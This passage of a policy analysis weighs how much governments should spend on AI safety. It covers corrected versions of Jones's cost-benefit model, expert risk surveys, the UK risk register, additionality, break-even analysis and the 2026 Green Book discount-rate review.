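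That answer fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person if annual GDP per person is $85,000. It would reduce the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending in ten-year blocks of income but the value of life in single years of consumption. A life worth 122 years of consumption is worth 12.2 ten-year blocks, and using 12.2 in the equation reduces the 4.23 to 0.42. The right side is then below the left even at s = 0. The first dollar returns 42 cents, so the best budget in the baseline case is zero. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%.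 That cut is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000 per person.

With a ten-year period, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The table shows the equation's solutions with and without this correction, with everything except the risk at its baseline value.

| Risk of extinction over ten years | Best share of GDP in Jones's units | Best share with consistent units |
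|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With consistent units, spending is worthwhile once the risk over the next ten years exceeds about 2.4%. Jones chose 1% to be cautious. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, although the question was not limited to the next ten years. If those figures applied to the coming decade, they would still justify an enormous budget. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century, which Shulman and Thornley used, is about 1% a decade, and at that level the baseline assumptions justify no spending.

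The 1.8% shortcut needs the same correction, because the 1.8% of one year's consumption, or $1,000 per person, has to cover the whole period. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, about 0.1% of GDP.

### The simulations

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones solved the model 10 million times, drawing each input uniformly at random from a range. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending can remove from 0% to 100%, and the share of this removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0% to 99%. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

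| Version | Average best share of GDP | Runs where the best share is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is very small or money hardly reduces it. The mismatch of units affects every row. A rough calculation with Jones's ranges suggests that, with consistent units, any spending would be worthwhile in about one in six basic runs, instead of two in three. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the proportion is about half. The headline claim, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, is that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. That claim therefore depends on a higher risk, or on more effective spending, than Jones meant to assume.

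To model altruism, Jones adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each of its members at twice an average living American, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. This raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5% in the baseline case, and from zero to about 5% with consistent units. Whether to spend anything can therefore depend on a modest concern for future people.

Reports of Jones's work give different dollar totals because they refer to different shares of GDP. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. The August slides end by describing a third of 1%, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify.

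### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also argues without a model, by comparing AI risk to the pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic, largely by limiting their own activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so similar spending might be reasonable. An earlier model, which Jones built with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, suggested that society would have paid as much as 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people.

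Jones concedes that the analogy has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. Also, about 1.3 million Americans died anyway, and the 4% and 0.3% figures don't show how many deaths the lost output prevented. A budget for AI safety depends on that kind of number.

The economist Judith Chevalier also points out that people who stayed at home during the pandemic primarily protected themselves, whereas a country that pays for AI safety protects everybody. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, prefers a comparison with asteroids, which also threaten the whole planet. By a generous estimate, a $3 billion US programme cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per expected death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million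 at which Jones's model values a life ten years from now.

The asteroid figure shows what a government has been willing to pay, which is not necessarily what it should pay. Chevalier suggests that the public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so public indifference is not an obvious explanation.

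### What perfect safety would be worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, for ever, to eliminate p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In the main case, where AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The paper concludes that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

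This share is much larger than anything in Jones's model, partly because the risk is ten times Jones's baseline and partly because the future at stake is much richer. By their formula, survival is worth almost 700 years of today's consumption, compared with 122 in Jones's model. But 87.5% is the share worth giving up to eliminate the risk entirely, and Growiec and Prettner have no formula for how spending lowers risk. Their result therefore puts an upper limit on what safety could be worth, but does not show whether a government should spend 0.1% of GDP or 10%.

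They also calculate the largest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. This depends heavily on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner accepts a 45% risk when risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5, which they consider realistic. When risk aversion is above 1, there is a limit to how much satisfaction wealth can bring.

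How close people already are to that ceiling depends on the level of consumption at which life is assumed to have no value. The printed results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for an American. On that scale, people already enjoy more than 99.5% of the satisfaction that wealth could bring, so growth can add almost nothing. The tolerable risk of 0.28% is mostly a consequence of this scale, since the same formula would give about 6% if the zero point were a hundredth of today's consumption.

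Both models also assume that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's work for taking this for granted. Readers who share this doubt can assume a lower initial risk. In Jones's own units, a 2% risk still justifies spending 23.2% of GDP, but with consistent units, lowering the initial risk from 3% to 2% would reduce the best budget to zero.

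### Budgets in computing power

Two papers from November 2026 measure the budget in computing power instead of money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computers between developing stronger models (50% at the start), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). Without putting a price on lives, Gan has a regulator fix how much service customers may lose and then look for the division that lowers the chance of catastrophe most, much as a British official would in a cost-effectiveness analysis.

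In Gan's scenario, if customers give up 11.5% of one industry's services over an 18-month burst of rapid progress, or about two months' worth, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. That is a far better return than in Jones's baseline, where giving up a year of US economic output lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. The gap comes almost entirely from their assumptions about safety research. Gan bases these numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate.

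In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what happens if those judgements are wrong. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without protection, the final model in the scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With all the company's computers on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no division of the computers can keep both promises.

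### When money buys little safety

All these results depend on how much risk a given amount of spending removes, and none of the models provides evidence on that. The table below uses consistent units and keeps Jones's assumptions that the risk is 1% and that half of it is removable. Only the cost of removing half the removable risk varies. The figures are based on an American GDP of $31 trillion.

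| Cost of removing half the removable risk | Return on the first dollar | Best yearly budget for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $0.42 | Nothing |
| $3.1 trillion | $4.23 | 2% of GDP, or about $620 billion |
| $310 billion | $42 | 0.5% of GDP, or about $170 billion |
| $31 billion | $423 | 0.09% of GDP, or about $27 billion |

The best budget is zero if spending barely reduces risk, small if a modest sum removes most of the risk, and largest in between. The claim that governments should spend hundreds of billions is therefore right only if safety spending is useful but fairly inefficient. Shulman and Thornley's assumption that $400 billion removes 0.1 percentage points of risk would fall between the second and third rows if it applied to AI alone.

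For a government that currently spends very little, the middle column matters more than the last one. Officials deciding whether to spend another $100 million need to know whether the next dollar returns more than a dollar, not whether the ideal budget is $27 billion or $620 billion. The estimates of that return differ between rows by a factor of a thousand.

The formula also assumes that money can always buy more research, with each dollar achieving a little less than the one before. Spending $310 billion a year would require 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, including computing time. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that in 2022 about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, though there are certainly more now. If only 10,000 people could do the work well, a budget of $10 billion would employ them all, and anything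 beyond that would mostly raise their pay. The best budget would then stay near $10 billion even if the value of life doubled, and a government that wanted more safety would have to train more researchers first.

When researchers are scarce, salaries are also a poor guide to what society gives up by employing them on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models, including an earlier one by Jones, in which inventors work on either ordinary technology or safety. Society then gives up whatever a safety researcher would otherwise have invented. If that was a cancer drug, the loss could be worth far more than the salary. If it was a more capable AI system, moving the researcher might reduce the risk both through the safety work and by slowing development.

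That second effect makes it hard to treat safety as a separate item in a budget. Lashkari, in a discussion of Jones's paper, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a dangerous model may need little public money, but it also delays any benefits from the model, and Jones's x doesn't include that loss. Gan's models include it as lost customer services. They also assume a limit on how fast safety knowledge can grow, however many computers a company uses. Once research reaches that limit, only more time can lower the risk further.

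## Estimating the risk and how far spending lowers it

The worked example's cut of 0.01 percentage points is a guess, and so are the risk formulas in the economists' models. An official who has to defend the figure can split it into three numbers: the chance of the disaster, the share of that chance that public action could remove, and the share of the removable part that this programme would remove beyond what would happen anyway. Suppose the chance is 1%, public action could remove half of it, and the programme would account for a fiftieth of that half:

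0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points

Most public argument is about how large the risk is, but a high risk justifies spending only if the spending would lower it. A country might face a 10% risk that no available programme can reduce, or a 0.1% risk that one cheap measure would halve.

### The National Risk Register

A British official might start with the National Risk Register, the public version of the government's internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and scores the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a score of 1 as a chance below 0.2%, 2 as 0.2% to 1%, 3 as 1% to 5%, 4 as 5% to 25%, and 5 as above 25%. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4. The scores cover the next five years for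 accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster.

Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, models and expert analysis, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes for the 2023 edition. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Officials could use this second method to estimate the chance that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. It would be harder to apply to a loss of control over AI systems, which could happen without an attacker.

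The register describes each risk as a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version once officials have discarded highly unlikely extremes. This suits emergency planning, but most of the expected loss in the worked example comes from the kind of extreme the method discards. The likelihood bands are also too wide for an appraisal. The lowest has no lower limit, so a risk of 0.19% and a risk of one in a billion both score 1. A programme could achieve the full reduction its supporters expect, 0.01 percentage points, without changing the score, because that is only a twentieth of the band's width.

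AI has no likelihood score of its own. The government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess it and 25 other chronic risks separately, in the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*. In reply to a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the existing edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The July edition kept that approach, although a sudden loss of control would be an acute emergency. In October, however, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would consider loss-of-control risk as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it.

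### What experts and forecasters expect

Without an official probability, an appraiser has to rely on surveys. The best known is the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Its main question, as described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely it is that future progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. The survey used four versions of this question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 10% for one version and 5% for the other three.

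Newer estimates come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The panel answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans. The institute's earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed.

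Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, which is a much lower threshold than in the other studies. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models.

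| Source | Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, earlier study | 22 experts and forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% in the concerned group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |
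| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on each risk | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities |
| *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* | 241 AI models | Same as the 2023 survey | Median 10% |

The highest probability in the table, 21.5%, is for the mildest outcome and the nearest deadline. That outcome, a loss of $100 billion, is not far outside present experience. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the 2026 panel expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 for an AI catastrophe that kills 800 million people. An official who put 21.5% into the worked example, where everybody dies, would be using the probability of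 a $100 billion loss as the probability of extinction. The panel's 10% could be misused in the same way, because the catastrophe it refers to could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive.

The answers also depend on who responds. Before the Harvard event that gave *Views on AI Existential Risk* its title, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average. This is probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may also be more concerned than those who do not, and each of their experts rated only the risks they specialised in.

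Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a survey at University College London in which only about 3% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. This question measures researchers' priorities rather than how likely they think extinction is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

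Asking more people would not remove the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts explains only about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed on a best guess. The AI models' estimates are much closer together, with 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. That agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes the human surveys.

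Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, which is true in the sense that there are no past cases to count. The surveys still help rule out extremes. Even the sceptical group's 0.12% is about one in 800, a risk few governments would ignore if the whole population could die. At the other end, hardly any large group of experts has a median estimate near certainty.

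### How much of the risk public action could remove

Saeri and colleagues provide the nearest thing to evidence on how far spending lowers the risk. They asked experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are, and if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the estimate falls from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The efforts would therefore remove a little under half of each risk, which is close to Jones's assumption that half the risk is removable.

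That support for Jones is weaker than it looks. The experts did not say which measures would work or what they would cost, and different experts may have imagined very different policies. The second future also includes efforts by companies, so the share of the risk that governments alone could remove is presumably smaller. The improvement was also suspiciously uniform across the 24 risks, which ranged from false information to environmental harm. The average score for each risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale of severity. Experts with detailed knowledge of what works against each risk would probably have given more varied answers, so the results may mostly reflect a general belief that effort helps.

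Even if half the risk is removable, no single programme can be credited with removing all of that half. The worked example assumes that £1 billion would buy a fiftieth of the achievable reduction. None of the surveys included a question about that share.

### What would happen without the programme

A programme's additionality is what it achieves beyond business as usual, also called the counterfactual. The counterfactual is hard to describe for AI because several other groups are trying to prevent the same disaster.

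AI companies test their own models and sometimes hold them back. In the 2026 panel's discussion of when a government would first restrict a model's release, some forecasters argued that voluntary restraint by industry takes the place of state action. Anthropic, for example, had recently withheld its Mythos model. If a company would have found and fixed a fault anyway, a public laboratory that finds it first adds only a few days or weeks of protection. But competition pushes companies to do less for safety than society would want, as Saeri and colleagues also argue.

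Public money can also displace private effort, which economists call crowding out. Suppose the programme hires 200 researchers, 120 of them from companies' safety teams, and the companies fill half of those vacancies with people new to the field. The total number of safety researchers then rises by 140, so 70% of the hiring is additional. A company might also cut its testing budget because the government now does the work for free. Public spending can instead increase private effort, for example if a company hires more safety staff in response to a critical public report.

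Other countries' programmes raise the same problem. If American and British teams test the same model for the same dangers, the second team adds only what the first one missed. That may be a lot, because finding ways around a model's safeguards takes ingenuity and different teams try different things, but it is less than the second team would have found alone. Governments can raise additionality by dividing the work between them.

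Safety work may also speed up deployment. Suppose testing makes each new model 20% less dangerous, but companies and their customers become so confident that five models come out in the time that four would have. Five models at 80% of the original danger carry the same total risk as four at full danger, so the programme has not improved safety, though people may benefit from the extra model. In the panel's forecasts, the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If faster progress causes all of that difference, a programme that made the rapid scenario only 0.125 percentage points more likely, and the slow one less likely by the same amount, would add 0.01 percentage points of risk. That would cancel the benefit in the worked example if the catastrophes in the forecasts and the example were equally deadly.

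Some evidence suggests that government testing leads companies to change their AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that they had repaired weaknesses found by British and American government testers. This confirms an early step in how the programme is meant to reduce risk, but it doesn't show whether the companies would have found the same weaknesses themselves, or how much each repair lowered the chance of a disaster. Government work on defences has also had results. In two British pilots, according to the Cabinet Office, frontier AI helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government computer systems.

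Governments have also affected who can use a model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models had already been released, and a government can issue such an order without a testing programme. To credit public testing with a decision like this, an appraiser would need to show that the government would have decided differently without the test results.

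The table shows how additionality affects the worked example. It treats the 0.01 points as an apparent effect, measured as though nobody else were working on the problem.

| Share of the effect that is additional | Apparent cut in risk needed to break even | Benefit-cost ratio if the apparent cut is 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 in a million | 14 |
| 50% | 14 in a million | 7 |
| 25% | 29 in a million | 3.5 |
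| 10% | 71 in a million | 1.4 |
| 5% | 143 in a million | 0.7 |

The programme fails the cost-benefit test if less than about 7% of its apparent effect is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the spending. A share that low is unlikely for research that no company would pay for, but quite possible for a laboratory that repeats tests the developers have already run.

### Working with weak probabilities

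The Green Book describes several ways to test an appraisal when officials do not trust its inputs. The simplest is sensitivity analysis, which changes one input and recalculates the result. The next table varies two of the three inputs and keeps the removable share at half. The risk estimates it uses are the sceptical group's, the 1% from the start of this section, and the concerned group's. The calculations assume that an existential catastrophe kills everyone and that the programme's research lowers the risk over the whole period.

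| Chance of the disaster | Programme removes 2% of the removable risk | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 14 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 280 | 28 | 2.8 |

If the programme removes 2% of the removable risk, it passes the cost-benefit test even on the sceptics' estimate. If it removes 0.02%, it fails at a risk of 1% and passes only on the highest risk estimates. Experts on AI risk have spent years debating how large the risk is, but a Treasury official would learn at least as much from a debate about how much of it the programme would remove.

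Changing one input at a time can mislead when the inputs move together. Scenario analysis avoids this by describing a few futures and setting all the inputs to fit each one. The panel's forecasters agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. That lack of time would also make public programmes less effective. Suppose public action could remove half of a 2% risk if progress is slow, but only a tenth of a 10% risk if it is rapid. The programme would then remove one percentage point of risk in both futures. An official who raised the risk to 10% but still assumed that the programme would remove half of it would conclude that it was worth five times as much in the rapid future.

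Another approach is to work backwards from the cost to the smallest cut in risk that would justify it. In the worked example, this switching value is about 7 in a million. The US Department of Homeland Security uses the same method, which it calls break-even analysis, for many of its security rules, because it rarely knows how much a rule lowers the chance of a terrorist attack. It estimates what the rule and an attack would each cost, then works out how many attacks the rule would have to prevent. For example, a rule that costs $100 million a year breaks even against a $5 billion attack if it prevents one every 50 years. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this method, which it also calls threshold analysis, when an important benefit has no reliable estimate.

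Break-even analysis works better for terrorism than for AI. Officials and the public have some idea of how often attacks happen, so they can judge whether preventing one attack in 50 years is plausible. Almost nobody has an intuition about one in 140,000, and a reader may accept a threshold just because it sounds low. The appraiser can make the threshold easier to judge by spelling out how the programme would reduce the risk. Suppose the laboratory examines 100 models over ten years, finds five dangerous faults that everyone else would have missed, and persuades developers to repair four. The programme then breaks even if each of those four faults had about a one in 560,000 chance of leading to the disaster. Whether the faults were that dangerous is still a guess, but the laboratory can keep records of the faults and repairs, and outside experts can judge how many of the faults the developers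 would have found themselves.

### When a guess is multiplied by an enormous loss

When the loss is £140 trillion, a £1 million grant breaks even if it lowers the risk by 7 in a billion. Nobody can prove that a particular conference, prize or documentary about AI fails to do that, so critics conclude that the method can justify almost anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, he can always name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

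Supporters of the calculation reply that leaving the number out of an appraisal is also a guess. If the other benefits are small, leaving it out has the same effect as setting the benefit from lower risk to zero, and few people who have studied the question believe that AI safety work has no effect. This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it gives no reason to choose 0.01 points over 0.0001 points, and the programme passes only with the larger figure.

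Supporters can also point out that the programme's effect on the risk is tiny but the risk itself, on most experts' estimates, is not. Governments routinely pay for tiny effects. A new crash barrier changes each driver's yearly chance of death by far less than one in 10,000. The barrier is a safer purchase because engineers have crash records from similar roads before and after barriers were installed, so they know that it lowers the risk and roughly by how much. With AI safety spending, it can be unclear whether the risk goes down or up. A published method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon may also show attackers what to look for, and a grant that lowers the risk by 7 in a billion on one estimate could raise it by as much on another.

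The objection is strongest against small grants with no clear mechanism, where a guess that the grant lowers the risk by 7 in a billion is as easy to defend as a guess that it raises the risk by the same amount. It is weaker against a testing laboratory that can list the faults it found. Officials could reasonably require every proposal that relies on a catastrophic loss to identify a mechanism, explain how the work might backfire, and name a checkable intermediate result. It would also be better to report the switching value than to enter £14 billion as if it were an estimate, because ministers could then see which part of the case is a judgement.

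An official can also test how much the case depends on the size of the loss by assuming a smaller one. If the disaster would kill 700,000 people in Britain instead of 70 million, the programme would have to cut the probability of disaster by about 0.07 percentage points to break even, seven times what its supporters claim. Smaller disasters are more likely, however. The median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event cost Britain £75 billion, roughly the whole $100 billion, the programme would have to cut its probability by 1.3 percentage points to break even. Britain would probably bear only part of a loss that large, which would make the required cut bigger. A minister who refuses to put a price on extinction could still fund the programme on this basis, but would need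 much stronger evidence that it works.

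## Discount rates and benefits that arrive decades away

The worked example's ratio of 14 is undiscounted. The programme's costs fall within ten years, but the disaster it might prevent could come in year 5 or year 95. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit in year 30 counts for 41% of its face value, and one in year 100 for 5%.

### The Ramsey rule

The formula behind the British rate is named after the economist Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a country should save. Suppose a planner can take £1 from people this year and give them £(1 + r) next year. The exchange breaks even when the satisfaction people lose this year equals the satisfaction they gain next year.

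Two things can make next year's pound worth less. The planner may care less about satisfaction simply because it comes later. This is pure time preference, and δ is its yearly rate. People may also be richer next year. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, each extra pound adds less satisfaction than before, and μ measures how quickly that happens: when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra pound falls by about μ%. The exchange then breaks even when:

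1 + r = (1 + δ) × (1 + g)^μ

For small rates this is almost the same as a simple sum, the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

The Treasury's old values were 0.5% for δ, 1 for μ and 2% for g, which give 2.5%. It then added the L term, a further 1% that it long described as an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

HM Treasury adopted this approach, called social time preference, in 2003. Before that it used the social opportunity cost of capital, the return the money would have earned in the private sector. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* argued for keeping social time preference when the Treasury reopened the question in December 2025, and the review that followed reached the same conclusion.

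### The 2026 review

Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept the structure of the formula but changed most of the numbers.

| Input | Old value | Recommended value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra consumption (μ) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 2% | 1.5% | 1% to 1.75% |
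| Adjustment for rare disasters | None | −0.5% | −1% to 0% |
| L term | 1% | 1% | |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% | |

The old growth figure was Britain's average from 1949 to 1999. The new one is close to the average of the last 50 years and to the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster. The disaster adjustment reflects the chance of severe economic shocks, which gives people a reason to save as a precaution. The higher μ matches the weight the review recommends for comparing rich and poor people alive today, which counts an extra pound 2.4 times as much for a person with half the income of another. Discounting a richer future and favouring poorer households both rest on the judgement that an extra pound matters less to richer people, so it makes sense to use the same number for both.

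The new values give a rate of:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom treat this as a guide and recommend 2%, after comparing it with a survey, other countries' rules and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds. In June 2026 those yields were 1.7% over 10 years and 2.2% over 20 or 30 years. Adding 1% for L, which they now justify as an allowance for economic risk, gives the 3% headline rate.

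Lower growth and a higher μ nearly cancel out, reducing μg only from 2% to 1.875%, so almost all of the cut in the headline rate comes from the disaster adjustment. The total is also uncertain, since the plausible ranges of its inputs allow anything from 1% to about 4.1%.

The Treasury's 3% discount rate does not include compensation for inflation, so comparing it with ordinary interest rates can mislead. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one speaker contrasts it with a yield of around 5% on five-year government bonds, which does include that compensation.

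### What the Treasury decided

The Treasury announced in early September that it would lower the discount rate to encourage investment (Reuters, *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*, 2026). It published its formal response on 28 October (EconoTimes, *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response*, 2026) and lists it alongside the review in *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3% rate in the Budget. By the University of York's count, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. They also promised to review the rate every five years. In the UK government's data book, the Department for Transport, whose value for a prevented death other departments use, lists discount rate changes to its guidance for December 2026.

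Ministers did not accept everything in the review. Two of the review's recommendations matter a great deal for AI safety, namely the rates for benefits more than 30 years away and the end of the separate rate for health. A department should check both against the Treasury's response before relying on them, because calculations that use them follow the review and may not match what the Green Book now requires.

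### Why the rate falls with time

In 2003, Britain became the first country to use declining discount rates in its official guidance. The case for them comes from uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3% or 1%. An official who wants the expected present value of a future £100 should average its present values at the two rates, which gives a different answer from discounting at the average rate of 2%.

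| £100 arrives in | Value at 3% | Value at 1% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £97.09 | £99.01 | £98.05 | 1.99% |
| 30 years | £41.20 | £74.19 | £57.70 | 1.85% |
| 100 years | £5.20 | £36.97 | £21.09 | 1.57% |
| 200 years | £0.27 | £13.67 | £6.97 | 1.34% |

For a benefit 100 years away, nearly 90% of the average comes from the 1% case. The further away the benefit is, the closer the combined rate gets to 1%.

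How fast official discount rates should fall depends on how uncertain long-run growth is. The Treasury's old schedule relied on historical American interest rates. Freeman and Groom instead used British consumption from 1830 to 2025, and found that its ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. The possibility that the economy settles into a different long-run pattern of growth does justify a decline. Many respondents to their survey expected growth to drift down from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

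| Years ahead | Old yearly rate | Recommended yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

Each of these forward rates applies only to the years in its own row. A benefit in year 100 is discounted at 3% a year for the first 30 years, at 2.5% for the next 45 and at 2.25% for the last 25. Beyond 125 years, the review recommends a direct analysis of welfare instead of a standard rate, partly because small errors compound. Over a century, a rate a quarter of a percentage point too high removes more than a fifth of a benefit's value.

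### The worked example with dates

Suppose the government pays the £100 million at the end of each year for ten years, and the programme would avert a disaster in year 30. At 3%, the costs have a present value of £853 million, and the calculation is:

£14 billion ÷ 1.03^30 = £5.77 billion

£5.77 billion ÷ £853 million = 6.8

At the old 3.5% discount rate, the ratio would be 6.0. The next table repeats the calculation for other dates, with the value of a life fixed at £2 million and the standard rates applied to everything.

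| Disaster would happen in | Ratio on the old schedule | Ratio on the recommended schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Year 30 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Year 60 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Year 100 | 0.86 | 1.28 |

For a disaster in year 100, the programme fails on the old schedule and passes on the recommended one. Cutting the headline rate to 3% would not be enough without the lower rates in later years, because a flat 3% gives a benefit-cost ratio of only 0.85.

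However, the choice of schedule affects whether the programme passes only if the disaster would come between about year 94 and year 110. The programme passes on both schedules if the disaster would come earlier, and fails on both if it would come later. Most people who worry about AI have much earlier dates in mind. If the danger lies within the next ten years, as in Jones's model, the new rate raises the ratio by only 2% or 3%, which hardly matters when the effect of the spending is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

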